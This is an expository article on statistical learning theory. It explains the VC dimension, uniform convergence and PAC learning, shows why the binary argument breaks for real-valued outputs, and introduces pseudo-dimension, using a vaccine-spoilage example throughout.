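# Why VC-dimension bounds do not carry over to real-valued outputs, and what replaces them

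## Learning guarantees and the VC dimension

Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how many examples a learner needs before a rule that fits them will also do well on new ones. Its central theorem concerns rules with two possible outputs, such as yes and no. For a set of such rules, a single number, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, determines whether learning from examples is possible and, up to modest factors, how many examples it requires.

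The VC dimension is named after two Soviet mathematicians, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who had drafted their results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971) contains the proofs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis wanted to know when one sample gives good estimates of the probabilities of a whole family of events at once. Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning by computer in 1984, and Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that the VC dimension determines which classes can be learned in that model. Neural networks output real numbers, so the theorem does not apply to them as it stands, but the measures that do cover them reuse many of its parts.

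### The learning problem

Suppose a clinic wants to predict whether a vaccine vial has spoiled in transit, using only the peak temperature x recorded by a sensor. A laboratory tests m vials and labels each one y = 1 if it is spoiled and y = 0 if it is good. To predict the labels of all later vials, the clinic considers only half-line functions f_a, which output 1 if x ≥ a and 0 otherwise. Each cutoff a gives a different function.

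In the general model, the examples (x, y) are independent draws from a probability distribution D that the learner does not know. The learner chooses a function f from a class F, here the half-lines. A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Here it is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. The true error L_D(f) is the average loss of f over D, and the sample error L_S(f) is its average loss over the m examples in the sample S. The learner can compute only the sample error, so the obvious strategy is to choose a function in F with the smallest sample error. This is called empirical risk minimization (ERM).

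Suppose first that a vial is spoiled exactly when its temperature is at least a*. Some function in the class then labels every vial correctly, so this is realizable learning. ERM picks a cutoff between the hottest good vial and the coolest spoiled vial in the sample. Let two intervals, one just below a* and one just above it, each hold a fraction ε of all vials. If the sample has a vial in each interval, the true error is at most ε. All m sampled vials miss a given interval with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the chance that at least one interval stays empty is at most 2e^(−εm). This bound drops to δ once m reaches log(2/δ)/ε (natural log). For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 106 vials are enough, whatever the distribution of temperatures. The argument comes from the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014).

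Real vials also spoil because of cracked seals, so no cutoff is perfect, and even the best one might mislabel 3% of vials. Agnostic learning requires only a function nearly as good as the best in the class, so the target becomes a true error of at most 3% + ε. In both settings, the sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices to reach the target with probability at least 1 − δ, and the same number must suffice for every distribution D that the setting allows. Learning with such a guarantee is usually called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

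### Uniform convergence

The sample error L_S(f) is a reliable estimate of the true error L_D(f) for a single function f chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent bounded quantities, the two errors differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²), where m is the number of examples. For m = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this bound is about 1.3%.

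ERM violates the condition because it chooses f using the sample. For example, the class of all functions from temperatures to labels contains one that gives the right label at the temperature of every tested vial and 0 at every other temperature. Its sample error is zero, but if exact temperatures never repeat, its true error is the fraction of vials that have spoiled.

The remedy is to demand that the two errors be close for every function in the class at once. A class has uniform convergence if, for any ε and δ, some sample size guarantees |L_S(f) − L_D(f)| ≤ ε for all f in F together, with probability at least 1 − δ, under any distribution. ERM then succeeds. Let f̂ be its choice and f* the best function in the class, and suppose all gaps are at most ε/2. Then

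L_D(f̂) ≤ L_S(f̂) + ε/2 ≤ L_S(f*) + ε/2 ≤ L_D(f*) + ε.

Every finite class has uniform convergence. Hoeffding's inequality bounds each function's probability of failure, and by the union bound, the probability that at least one function fails is at most the sum of these probabilities. That sum is at most 2|F|e^(−2mε²), where |F| is the number of functions, so log(2|F|/δ)/(2ε²) examples suffice. For the half-lines, |F| is infinite and the formula gives no finite sample size, although 106 vials were enough in the realizable case. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David offer a rough workaround, which is to count only the functions a computer can represent. If it stores each parameter in, say, 64 bits, p parameters give at most 2^(64p) functions. But the sample size then depends on the machine's number format, which is unrelated to the vials.

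### Shattering

A better way to measure a class is to count the labelings its functions can produce on a few points. A class shatters a set of k points if its functions produce all 2^k ways of labeling them with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets. Proving that the dimension is at least d requires finding one shattered set of d points, while proving that it is at most d requires showing that no set of d + 1 points is shattered.

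Half-lines have VC dimension 1. A half-line can label a single point 1 or 0, depending on whether the cutoff is below or above it. With two points x₁ < x₂, no half-line gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, since a half-line that contains x₁ also contains every larger point. Intervals, which output 1 inside and 0 outside, have VC dimension 2. They produce all four labelings of two points, but they cannot label three points 1, 0, 1 in increasing order. Blumer and colleagues extend the example to unions of intervals. Unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s, and the class of all finite unions has infinite VC dimension.

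Linear classifiers in n dimensions output 1 when w·x + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, where w is a weight vector and b is an offset. Their VC dimension is n + 1. They shatter the set containing the origin and the n standard unit vectors. To produce any given labeling, we set each weight to +1 or −1 to match the label of its unit vector, and b to +1/2 or −1/2 to match the label of the origin. Because b is smaller in magnitude than each weight, it doesn't change the labels of the unit vectors.

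To prove the upper bound, Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, treats the offset as one more weight by giving each point an extra coordinate equal to 1. Any n + 2 points then become vectors in n + 1 dimensions, so some combination α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … equals zero without all the α's being zero. We can flip the signs if necessary so that at least one α is negative. Suppose a classifier with weights w assigns label 0 to the points where α is negative and label 1 to the rest. Then every product αᵢ(w·xᵢ) is zero or positive, and at least one is strictly positive. But the products add up to w·0 = 0, so no classifier can produce this labeling, and no set of n + 2 points can be shattered. In the plane, lines can therefore shatter three points but never four.

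In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of parameters, which is common but not always true. The class of functions that output 1 exactly where sin(θx) is positive has a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension. A class of k functions has VC dimension at most log₂ k, but it can be much smaller. Blumer and colleagues point out that for linear classifiers on strings of n bits, counting functions gives a sample complexity that grows like n², while using the VC dimension reduces the growth to n.

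### From finite VC dimension to uniform convergence

A finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence. The proof in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David comes down to six steps.

1. Compare two samples. The true error of f depends on its behavior at every possible input. So imagine a second sample S′ of m fresh examples, which exists only for the sake of the proof. The true error is the average of L_S′(f) over all such samples. It follows that the expected largest gap between L_D(f) and L_S(f), over all f in the class, is no greater than the expected largest gap between L_S′(f) and L_S(f).

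2. Swap at random. All 2m examples come independently from the same distribution, so exchanging the first example of S with the first of S′ changes no probabilities, and likewise for every other pair. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether to exchange it. From here on the 2m examples stay fixed, and the coins are the only source of chance.

3. Keep only the labelings. Two functions that give the same labels to the 2m points make the same mistakes on them, and therefore have the same gap however the coins fall. An infinite class thus shrinks to a finite list of labelings, at most 2^(2m) of them.

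4. Count the labelings. If the class has VC dimension d, the Sauer-Shelah lemma caps their number at a polynomial in m.

5. Bound the gap for one labeling. It is an average of m independent terms, each between −1 and 1 and zero on average. By Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds ρ in size with probability at most 2e^(−mρ²/2).

6. Apply the union bound. The probability that any labeling has a gap above ρ is at most the number of labelings times 2e^(−mρ²/2).

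The lemma in step 4 is what makes the sum in step 6 small. On k points, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(k,0) + C(k,1) + … + C(k,d)

labelings, where C(k,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of k. For k ≥ d ≥ 1 this is at most (ek/d)^d. With d = 3 and 100 points the sum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751, against 2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30 conceivable labelings. Half-lines attain the bound exactly: k distinct points on a line leave k + 1 essentially different places for a cutoff, and the formula for d = 1 gives 1 + k. Norbert Sauer, Saharon Shelah with Micha Perles, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis all found the lemma independently. Perles, by one account in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, forgot that he had proved it and later proved it again.

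The proof uses a stronger claim, that on any finite set, a class produces no more labelings than the set has shattered subsets, including the empty set. A shattered subset has at most d points, and the formula counts the subsets of that size or smaller. Sutherland proves the claim by induction. If the class produces only one labeling, the claim holds because the empty set is shattered. Otherwise, some functions disagree on a point x, and the class can be split into those with f(x) = 1 and those with f(x) = 0. The two halves have no labeling in common, and by induction each half shatters at least as many subsets as it has labelings. None of these subsets contains x. If both halves shatter the same subset T, the full class shatters both T and T with x added, which makes up for counting T twice.

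For example, let d = 3 and m = 10,000. Then the class can label the 20,000 points in at most about 1.3 × 10^12 ways. For ρ = 0.1, step 5 gives each labeling a failure probability of at most 2e^(−50), or about 4 × 10^(−22), so the sum in step 6 is at most about 5 × 10^(−10). If all 2^20,000 labelings were possible, the sum would be far larger than 1.

Using a closely related argument, Sutherland shows that the expected largest excess of true error over sample error is at most √(2d(log m + 1 − log d)/m), which is 0.074 in this example. For a class that shatters samples of every size, the same calculation gives a bound of about 1.2 for every m, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

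### The equivalence theorem and its rates

For two-valued functions with the 0-1 loss, the converse also holds. Finite VC dimension, uniform convergence, agnostic learnability and realizable learnability are equivalent, and if any algorithm can learn a class, so can every form of ERM. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call this the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. So if a class has infinite VC dimension, switching from ERM to another algorithm does not restore the guarantee.

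The VC dimension also determines the sample complexity, up to constant factors and one logarithm:

| Setting | Examples necessary | Examples sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Realizable | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Agnostic | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

*A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, proves the lower bound in the realizable row. The number of examples needed grows as d/ε in the realizable setting, ignoring logarithms, and as d/ε² in the agnostic one, so halving ε doubles the data in the first case and quadruples it in the second. In the realizable setting, a single mistake rules a function out, and a function with true error ε makes no mistakes on m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). In the agnostic setting, every function makes mistakes, so the learner must distinguish an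 error rate of 30%, for example, from one of 30% + ε, while sample averages fluctuate by about 1/√m.

Blumer and colleagues give constants for the realizable case. A method that always returns a function from the class that fits the sample perfectly needs at most the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) examples. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is 3,851 examples for lines in the plane and 1,284 for the half-lines. The direct argument gives 106 for the half-lines, about a twelfth as many. A correct general bound can therefore be far larger than the number of examples the problem requires.

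### Why finite dimension is necessary

The converse rests on a "no free lunch" argument, which *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2024) sets out for shattered sets. Suppose the class shatters some set of 2m points. Let D pick points uniformly from this set, and choose each point's label by a fair coin toss. Some function in the class matches any labeling of the set, so the problem is realizable. The learner sees m examples, so it sees at most half of the points, and their labels carry no information about the rest. On each unseen point it is wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected error, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one labeling gives an expected error of at least 1/4. For that labeling, the true error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

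If the VC dimension is infinite, this construction works for every sample size m, so no single sample size is enough for all distributions. The hard labeling may change with m and with the learner. As Sutherland notes, there need not be one distribution on which a learner keeps failing as the sample grows.

Variants of the construction give the lower bounds in the table. For the realizable rate, the distribution puts most of its probability on one shattered point and spreads the rest over the other d − 1. The learner rarely sees those other points, and for m > d/2 its error under the worst labeling exceeds (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1/100. For the agnostic rate, the label at each of d shattered points is a slightly biased coin toss. The learner needs on the order of 1/ε² tosses of each coin to find out which way it is biased, so it needs on the order of d/ε² examples in total.

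### The worst case, and the cost of computing

Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to learn, and does not include computing time. Finding a function that minimizes error on the sample, as ERM requires, can be computationally hard. When some linear classifier fits the data perfectly, Blumer and colleagues use linear programming to find one in polynomial time. For some other classes of finite VC dimension, fitting the sample is NP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem.

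The guarantee also covers the worst distribution and the worst labeling in the class, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. In *VC Theory Overview*, Skalse (2023) applies this to neural networks used as binary classifiers. With ordinary activation functions, their VC dimension is finite but very large, so the bounds call for far more data than networks need in practice. The bounds also get worse as the network grows, while real performance typically improves. Skalse argues that the theorems still apply to networks, though some people conclude otherwise, and that one can construct labelings that a network can express but needs an enormous sample to learn. Such labelings rarely come up in real problems, but the bound has to cover them, so it is loose for the labelings that do come up.

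## Why the binary argument breaks for real-valued outputs

For a clinic deciding which vials to inspect first, a probability of spoilage is more useful than a yes or no. The functions in the class then map each temperature to a number between 0 and 1, and a loss such as the absolute loss |f(x) − y| replaces the 0-1 loss. Most of the six-step proof of uniform convergence still works. The comparison with a second sample and the random swaps work for any loss, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to any loss between 0 and 1. The proof fails at step 3, which reduces an infinite class to a finite list of labelings.

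### The step that fails

The binary proof needs only a finite list of labelings. The length of this list replaces the number of functions |F| in the union bound (Bloch, Davenport and Romberg, 2024, Georgia Tech lecture notes).

A class of real-valued functions can produce infinitely many different losses on a finite sample. Consider the constant functions f_c(x) = c, where c can be any number between 0 and 1. On a vial with label 0, the absolute loss of f_c is c, so the class produces infinitely many losses on that one vial. The union bound then adds the same positive bound on the failure probability infinitely many times, so the sum is infinite.

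Yet constant functions are easy to learn. Changing c by 0.01 changes every loss by at most 0.01, so a union bound over the 101 values 0, 0.01, ..., 1 extends to all the values in between with a small extra error. The failed step therefore invalidates the proof without showing that learning is impossible.

Rounding works for the constants because the same 101 functions are enough for samples of every size. In a richer class, outputs rounded to 101 levels can still form up to 101^(2m) patterns on 2m points, a number that grows too fast for the union bound, just as 2^(2m) does in the binary case. A general proof therefore also needs a bound on the number of patterns, like the one the Sauer-Shelah lemma gives for binary labelings. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues prove such a bound for rounded functions in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability*. The covering number,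 the number of functions needed to approximate the whole class on a sample, usually replaces the count of labelings. *The Pseudo-Dimension and Fat-Shattering Dimension*, a chapter of the 1999 textbook *Neural Network Learning*, introduces covering numbers as a generalization of that count.

### What a threshold keeps

Another way to get a finite count is to fix a level and replace each output with 1 if it is above the level and 0 otherwise. The resulting two-valued functions form the sign class, and the whole binary theory applies to them. VC bounds for neural networks are bounds for the sign class. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) defines the VC dimension of a real-valued class as that of its sign class at level 0.

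Recent work on transformers, the networks behind current language models, follows the same convention. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an input as accepted when the network's final number is above 0. "Real-valued" in the title refers to exact arithmetic inside the network. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) thresholds the output for binary classification and takes the highest-scoring token for text generation. It contrasts its approach, which allows arbitrary real weights, with earlier bounds that depend on the size of the weights and the scale of the outputs.

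Thresholding discards the size of the output. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in every case, and another gives it 0.99. With a threshold at 1/2, both models are always right, so their 0-1 error is zero. Their logarithmic losses, −ln 0.51 and −ln 0.99, are about 0.67 and 0.01. The first model's loss is only slightly better than the 0.69 of a model that ignores its input and always answers 1/2.

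Multiplying every output of a network by 1,000 changes none of the signs, so the VC dimension of the sign class at level 0 stays the same. But the distance between the outputs and their targets can change enormously, so no bound that depends only on the signs can control that distance.

A VC bound on the sign class is still useful for bounding the 0-1 error of the thresholded prediction. If the sign class has VC dimension d and the sample has on the order of d/ε² examples, then with high probability, all functions in the class simultaneously mislabel a share of new cases within ε of the share they mislabel in the sample. This includes a network trained by minimizing the logarithmic loss. For a next-token generator that outputs its highest-scoring token, the analogous guarantee concerns how often that token is wrong, regardless of the probability the model assigned to it.

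A bound on the average loss of real-valued outputs does bound the error rate of the labels obtained by thresholding them. When the true label is 0 or 1 and the threshold is 1/2, every wrong prediction has an absolute loss of at least 1/2, so the error rate is at most twice the average absolute loss. Every wrong prediction also has a logarithmic loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so an average logarithmic loss of 0.069 implies an error rate of at most about 10%. The models with probabilities 0.51 and 0.99 show that an error rate of zero does not imply a comparably small logarithmic loss.

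### An unlearnable class whose sign class has VC dimension 0

Let F be the set of all functions from some infinite set of inputs to the interval from 1/2 to 1. With a threshold at 0, every function in F gives every input the label 1. The resulting sign class contains only one function, so it cannot shatter a single point. Its VC dimension is therefore 0, and learning these labels requires no data.

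Learning the output values is impossible. The proof adapts the no-free-lunch argument that Sutherland gives for binary labels, replacing the labels 0 and 1 with the values 1/2 and 1.

1. Choose 2n inputs and let the distribution D draw each of them with equal probability. Toss a fair coin for each input to decide whether its correct value is 1/2 or 1. Every possible outcome is a function in F, so the problem is realizable.

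2. Give the learner n examples. They include at most n of the 2n inputs, so a new draw is an input that the learner has not seen with probability at least 1/2.

3. Suppose the learner predicts v for an unseen input, with v between 1/2 and 1. Its error is v − 1/2 or 1 − v, each with probability 1/2. The average is ½(v − ½) + ½(1 − v) = 1/4, whatever v is. Predictions outside the interval do worse.

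4. The expected absolute error is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. This is an average over the coin tosses, so at least one fixed function in F gives this learner an expected error of at least 1/8.

A learner that keeps its predictions between 1/2 and 1 never has an error above 1/2. For its average error to reach 1/8, the error must exceed 1/16 with probability at least 1/7. The argument works for every n, so no sample size guarantees an error of at most 1/16 with probability above 6/7.

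Spreading the distribution over more inputs raises the lower bound on the error. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* does this for binary labels, and the same method works here. With kn inputs instead of 2n, a new draw is missing from the sample with probability at least 1 − 1/k, so the bound rises from 1/8 to (1 − 1/k)/4, which approaches 1/4 as k grows. The constant prediction 3/4 already has an error of at most 1/4 for every target in F, without any data. Therefore, no learning algorithm can guarantee a lower error than that constant in the worst case.

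Checking only the threshold at 0 misses the problem because every output lies above it, but at level 3/4 the sign class of F shatters every finite set. Checking all levels is a valid test. An output between 0 and 1 equals the fraction of levels in that interval that lie below it, so a function's average output is the average, over the levels, of the probability that its output exceeds the level. If the sign classes at all levels have VC dimension at most d, the sample averages therefore converge to the true averages for all functions at once. Alon and colleagues attribute the corresponding dimension, which uses one common level for all points, to Vapnik. The pseudo-dimension also lets the level vary from point to point. Hole (1996), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Generalization Bounds for Real Valued Neural Networks*, likewise derived guarantees for networks with real outputs directly from the VC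 dimension.

Ordinary networks avoid this counterexample if the last layer has an adjustable offset. Subtracting t from the offset turns a threshold at t into a threshold at 0, so the sign classes at all levels are the same. A bound for real outputs still needs an extra argument. For example, *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) starts from known bounds that cover only the signs of a network's outputs, and bounds the pseudo-dimension by applying them to a network with one more input and one more weight.

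### A learnable class whose sign class has infinite VC dimension

The VC dimension can also mislead in the opposite direction. Consider linear functions f_w(x) = w·x on an infinite-dimensional space, such as the infinite sequences of numbers whose squares have a finite sum. The weight vector w and the input x each have length at most 1, so all outputs lie between −1 and 1.

Take d inputs e₁, …, e_d of length 1, each perpendicular to all the others. To produce any pattern of signs s₁, …, s_d, with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1, choose

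w = (s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + s_d e_d)/√d.

The squared length of w is d × (1/d) = 1, so w is allowed, and w·eᵢ = sᵢ/√d has the required sign. The functions therefore shatter these d points with a threshold at 0. The space contains any number of perpendicular vectors, so the sign class has infinite VC dimension, and by the equivalence theorem no algorithm can learn it. Changing the threshold does not help, because giving all the points a shared component shifts their outputs together, and the construction then shatters them around any level between −1 and 1.

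For the absolute loss and targets between −1 and 1, limiting the length of the weight vector makes the real-valued outputs themselves learnable from on the order of 1/ε² samples, regardless of the dimension of the space.

The reason seems to be that the construction has to use small outputs to shatter many points. For any allowed w, the squares of the outputs w·e₁, …, w·e_d add up to at most the squared length of w, which is at most 1, so at least one output has size at most 1/√d. Shattering 100 such points requires an output of size 0.1 or less, and shattering 10,000 requires one of size 0.01 or less. A learner that must predict signs has to get even an output of size 0.01 on the correct side of zero, while a learner allowed an absolute error of 0.05 can predict zero for it.

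The no-free-lunch argument weakens for the same reason. It needs 2n shattered points to force an error on a learner with n examples. If these points are perpendicular and equally likely, the average size of the outputs is at most 1/√(2n) for every function in the class, so always predicting 0 has at most that error. With 5,000 examples, the construction can force an error of at most 0.01. By contrast, in the class of functions into the interval from 1/2 to 1, the two possible values stay 1/2 apart however many points the construction uses.

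Alon and colleagues state that, for functions with values between 0 and 1, a finite dimension is still sufficient for uniform convergence but no longer necessary. This holds whether the dimension is defined with one threshold for all points or a separate threshold for each point.

### Computers have finite precision

*Learning In Practice* (2019) points out that many machine learning guarantees assume real numbers, while the algorithms run on numbers of 64, 32 or 16 bits. At any of these precisions, a network with a fixed number of stored weights can compute only finitely many functions, so one might object that the theory of infinite classes is unnecessary.

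The objection is correct as far as it goes. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves the finite-class bound, which asks for ln(2|F|/δ)/(2ε²) examples, for any loss between 0 and 1, so it covers absolute loss as well as 0-1 loss. It needs no thresholds and no VC dimension. For a network with 10^9 weights of 16 bits each and a target gap of 0.1, the calculation is:

- The weights take up 16 × 10^9 bits, so |F| is at most 2^(1.6 × 10^10).
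- The natural logarithm of |F| is at most 1.6 × 10^10 × 0.693 ≈ 1.11 × 10^10.
- Dividing by 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 gives about 5.5 × 10^11 examples.

The confidence level barely affects the number of examples required, since δ = 0.01 adds only about 265. The requirement is roughly 555 examples per weight. With one example per weight, the bound on the gap is about 2.4, which is vacuous because the loss never exceeds 1. The examples must also be independent, and neighboring words in a document are not, so for a language model an example might be a whole document. At 1,000 words per document, 5.5 × 10^11 examples would contain 5.5 × 10^14 words.

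If the loss ranges over an interval of length b instead of 1, the bound requires b² times as many examples, so a loss between 0 and 10 would require 5.5 × 10^13. Storing the same network's weights in 64 bits also requires four times as much data, even if the extra digits make no noticeable difference to the predictions, because the formula counts functions regardless of how close their outputs are.

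Both counterexamples still matter in practice on a computer. Suppose the inputs are 64-bit numbers and the class contains every function from them to the values 1/2 and 1. The class is finite, with 2^(2^64) functions, but for a gap of 0.1 the finite-class bound requires about 35 times as many examples as there are possible inputs. The no-free-lunch argument still applies with n = 2^63, so even after about 9 × 10^18 examples, the expected error on the worst function is at least 1/8. The difficulty is therefore not merely a weakness of the bound. In the linear example, a computer must limit the space to finitely many coordinates. With a million 16-bit weights, the finite-class bound requires about 5.5 × 10^8 examples for a gap of 0.1. That number rises with every added coordinate, while the bound based on the length of w stays the same.

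Finite precision limits the VC dimension of the sign class. A class of k functions can shatter at most log₂ k points, so a network with 16-bit weights can shatter at most 16 points per weight. With exact real weights, the number can be much higher. To prove their lower bound, Bartlett and colleagues build a network that stores a table of labels in the binary digits of its weights. Each of n weights holds m digits, and each input selects which digit the network outputs. The network shatters nm points with a total number of weights proportional to n + m. A 16-bit weight could hold at most 16 of those digits. Dooley and colleagues find a limit even under exact arithmetic: a transformer that reads T input vectors cannot extract the m-th binary digit of an input number if m grows faster than T⁴.

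Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024) observe in *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure* that the finite-class bound shrinks at a rate of 1/√N with N examples, but that its constant can be so large that the bound is of little use at realistic sample sizes. They use finite precision to derive an alternative that accounts for the distances between data points. It depends on how far, on average, the probability in the sample would have to move to match the true distribution. To bound this distance, they represent the finite set of possible data points in m dimensions. On a line (m = 1), the rate is 1/√N, but placing the points on a line distorts the distances between them, and the constant grows with the number of points. With three or more dimensions, the rate slows to N^(−1/m), but the constant is typically much smaller. The best choice of m therefore depends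 on N, and for moderate samples it can give a tighter bound than the faster rate does.

### Inapplicable bounds and loose bounds

Critics of VC theory argue either that its bounds do not apply to neural networks or that they apply but are too loose to be useful. Skalse's 2023 overview rejects the first criticism and accepts the second. This position is correct for functions that output 0 or 1, which are the functions the overview considers.

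The reply does not automatically extend to other losses. Skalse's overview treats a problem with n labels as n binary problems, and describes the extension to regression as possible but "a bit more involved". The two counterexamples show that this extension has to replace the VC dimension of the sign class with a measure that depends on the size of the outputs.

More data can tighten a loose bound. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, an essay on a Bayesian theory of neural networks, Skalse argues that classical theory fully explains why networks generalize when data are unlimited. Asked in the comments for the theorem behind this claim, Skalse cites the agnostic VC bound for binary classification. Skalse thinks classical theory does not explain success with little data, such as a network with 500,000 parameters that performs well after training on 50,000 images of handwritten digits.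 If each weight has 16 bits and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the finite-class bound for this network allows a gap of about 7.4 between training and expected loss. The bound is valid for any loss in that range and would become informative with enough images.

For functions into the interval from 1/2 to 1, the VC bound at level 0 is as tight as possible because the thresholded predictions are never wrong, even with no data. But the bound applies to the thresholded loss, not to the absolute error, which can stay at 1/8 or more however large the sample is.

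The remedies differ too. Skalse suggests addressing looseness by assuming that some functions are more probable than others and allowing the learner more data for the improbable ones. Weighted versions of the finite-class bound do this, and they work for any bounded loss. But even a perfectly tight weighted bound on the 0-1 loss would not distinguish a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.51 from one that gives it 0.99.

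## Pseudo-dimension

A fixed threshold at 0 cannot distinguish functions whose values all lie between 1/2 and 1. The pseudo-dimension avoids this by giving every point its own threshold. According to *Neural Network Learning* (Anthony and Bartlett, 1999), the statistician David Pollard introduced it in 1984. In the early 1990s, David Haussler used it to extend PAC learning to real-valued outputs and general losses.

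### A threshold for each point

A class F pseudo-shatters the points x₁, …, x_m if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_m for which F produces all 2^m patterns of "above" and "below". For each pattern, some function f in F must have f(xᵢ) > rᵢ at every point marked "above" and f(xᵢ) ≤ rᵢ at every point marked "below". The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set that F pseudo-shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

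The thresholds can differ from point to point, but they cannot depend on the pattern, as *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) points out. If they could, a single function would produce every pattern, because we could set each threshold above or below the function's output as the pattern required.

The pseudo-dimension of F is the VC dimension of the regions under the graphs of its functions. The region for f consists of all pairs (x, t) with t < f(x). A function that outputs 1 inside the region and 0 outside it is binary, so the binary theory applies to the class of these functions. F pseudo-shatters the points xᵢ with thresholds rᵢ exactly when the regions shatter the pairs (xᵢ, rᵢ). A shattered set never contains two pairs with the same x, because a graph that passes above the higher threshold also passes above the lower one.

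Keeping only the pairs with t = 0 gives the sign class at level 0, so the VC dimension of that class is at most the pseudo-dimension of F. If the functions in F output only 0 and 1, the two dimensions are equal.

### Vector spaces of functions

A vector space of functions contains every weighted sum of its members. If F is a vector space of dimension k, its pseudo-dimension is exactly k. It is at least k because we can choose k points at which the functions in F take every possible combination of k values, so for any thresholds at those points, they produce every pattern of values above and below.

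The upper bound adapts the proof for linear classifiers. For any k + 1 points there are numbers αᵢ, not all zero, with Σ αᵢ f(xᵢ) = 0 for every f in F. Given any thresholds rᵢ, we can ensure that Σ αᵢ rᵢ ≥ 0, and that at least one αᵢ is positive if this sum is zero, by negating every αᵢ if necessary. Suppose some f in F were above its threshold exactly where αᵢ > 0. Then every term of Σ αᵢ(f(xᵢ) − rᵢ) would be at least zero, and strictly positive wherever αᵢ > 0. But the sum equals −Σ αᵢ rᵢ, which is either negative, or zero with at least one αᵢ positive. Both cases are contradictions, so no function in F produces this pattern.

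Linear functions of n inputs with an offset have pseudo-dimension n + 1. Polynomials of degree at most 2 in three variables have ten coefficients and pseudo-dimension 10. If the three inputs can only be 0 or 1, then x² = x for each input, so the three squared terms are redundant and the pseudo-dimension drops to 7.

Most classes with bounded outputs are not vector spaces, but two rules extend the result to some of them. A subset of a k-dimensional vector space has pseudo-dimension at most k. Passing all outputs through the same nondecreasing function never raises the pseudo-dimension, a theorem that Anthony and Bartlett attribute to Haussler. The clinic could use the logistic curves 1/(1 + e^(−(wx + b))) to turn a temperature into a probability of spoilage. By these rules, the curves have pseudo-dimension at most 2.

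### Increasing functions

The clinic may not want to assume a logistic curve, only that a hotter vial is at least as likely to have spoiled as a cooler one. With temperatures rescaled to [0,1], the class then contains all nondecreasing functions from [0,1] to [0,1].

At any single level u, the set of temperatures with f(x) > u is a half-line containing every temperature above some cutoff. Such half-lines have VC dimension 1, so the VC dimension is 1 at every level.

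With separate thresholds the dimension is infinite, because nondecreasing functions can produce every pattern of above and below on any d temperatures, however large d is. With the temperatures in increasing order, the i-th one gets the threshold (2i − 1)/(2d). A function has the value i/d there if it should be above the threshold, and (i − 1)/d if it should be below. The value at the next point is at least i/d in either case, so the function never decreases. For d = 3 the thresholds are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and the values 1/3, 1/3 and 1 give the pattern above, below, above.

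The table compares the VC dimension at one level, the largest VC dimension at any level shared by all points, and the pseudo-dimension.

| Class | One level | Any shared level | Separate levels | Learnable with absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All functions with values in [1/2, 1] | 0 at level 0 | infinite | infinite | no |
| Linear functions of n inputs with an offset, clipped to [0, 1] | n + 1 at level 1/2 | n + 1 | n + 1 | yes |
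| Increasing functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] | 1 at level 1/2 | 1 | infinite | yes |
| Functions on 1, 2, 3, … with 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ e^(−x) | 2 at level 0.1 | infinite | infinite | yes |

The last class is an example from Alon and colleagues. Its functions can exceed the level u only at points where e^(−x) > u, so the VC dimension is finite at each positive level but grows without limit as u approaches 0. The class is still easy to learn. Beyond x = 4 every function in it is below 0.007, so a learner that accepts an error of that size can predict 0 there and needs to estimate only four values.

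### Why shared levels are enough

The increasing functions are learnable because, as noted earlier, an output between 0 and 1 equals the fraction of levels below it:

f(x) = ∫₀¹ 1[f(x) > u] du,

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

If we average this identity over the sample and over the distribution, then subtract, we find that the gap between the sample average and the true average of f is the integral, over all u, of the gap between the sample frequency and the probability of the event f(x) > u. The largest gap over the class is therefore at most the average, over levels u, of the largest gap at each level. Uniform convergence at a single level is a binary problem, so if the VC dimension is at most d at every level, the binary theorem bounds every term.

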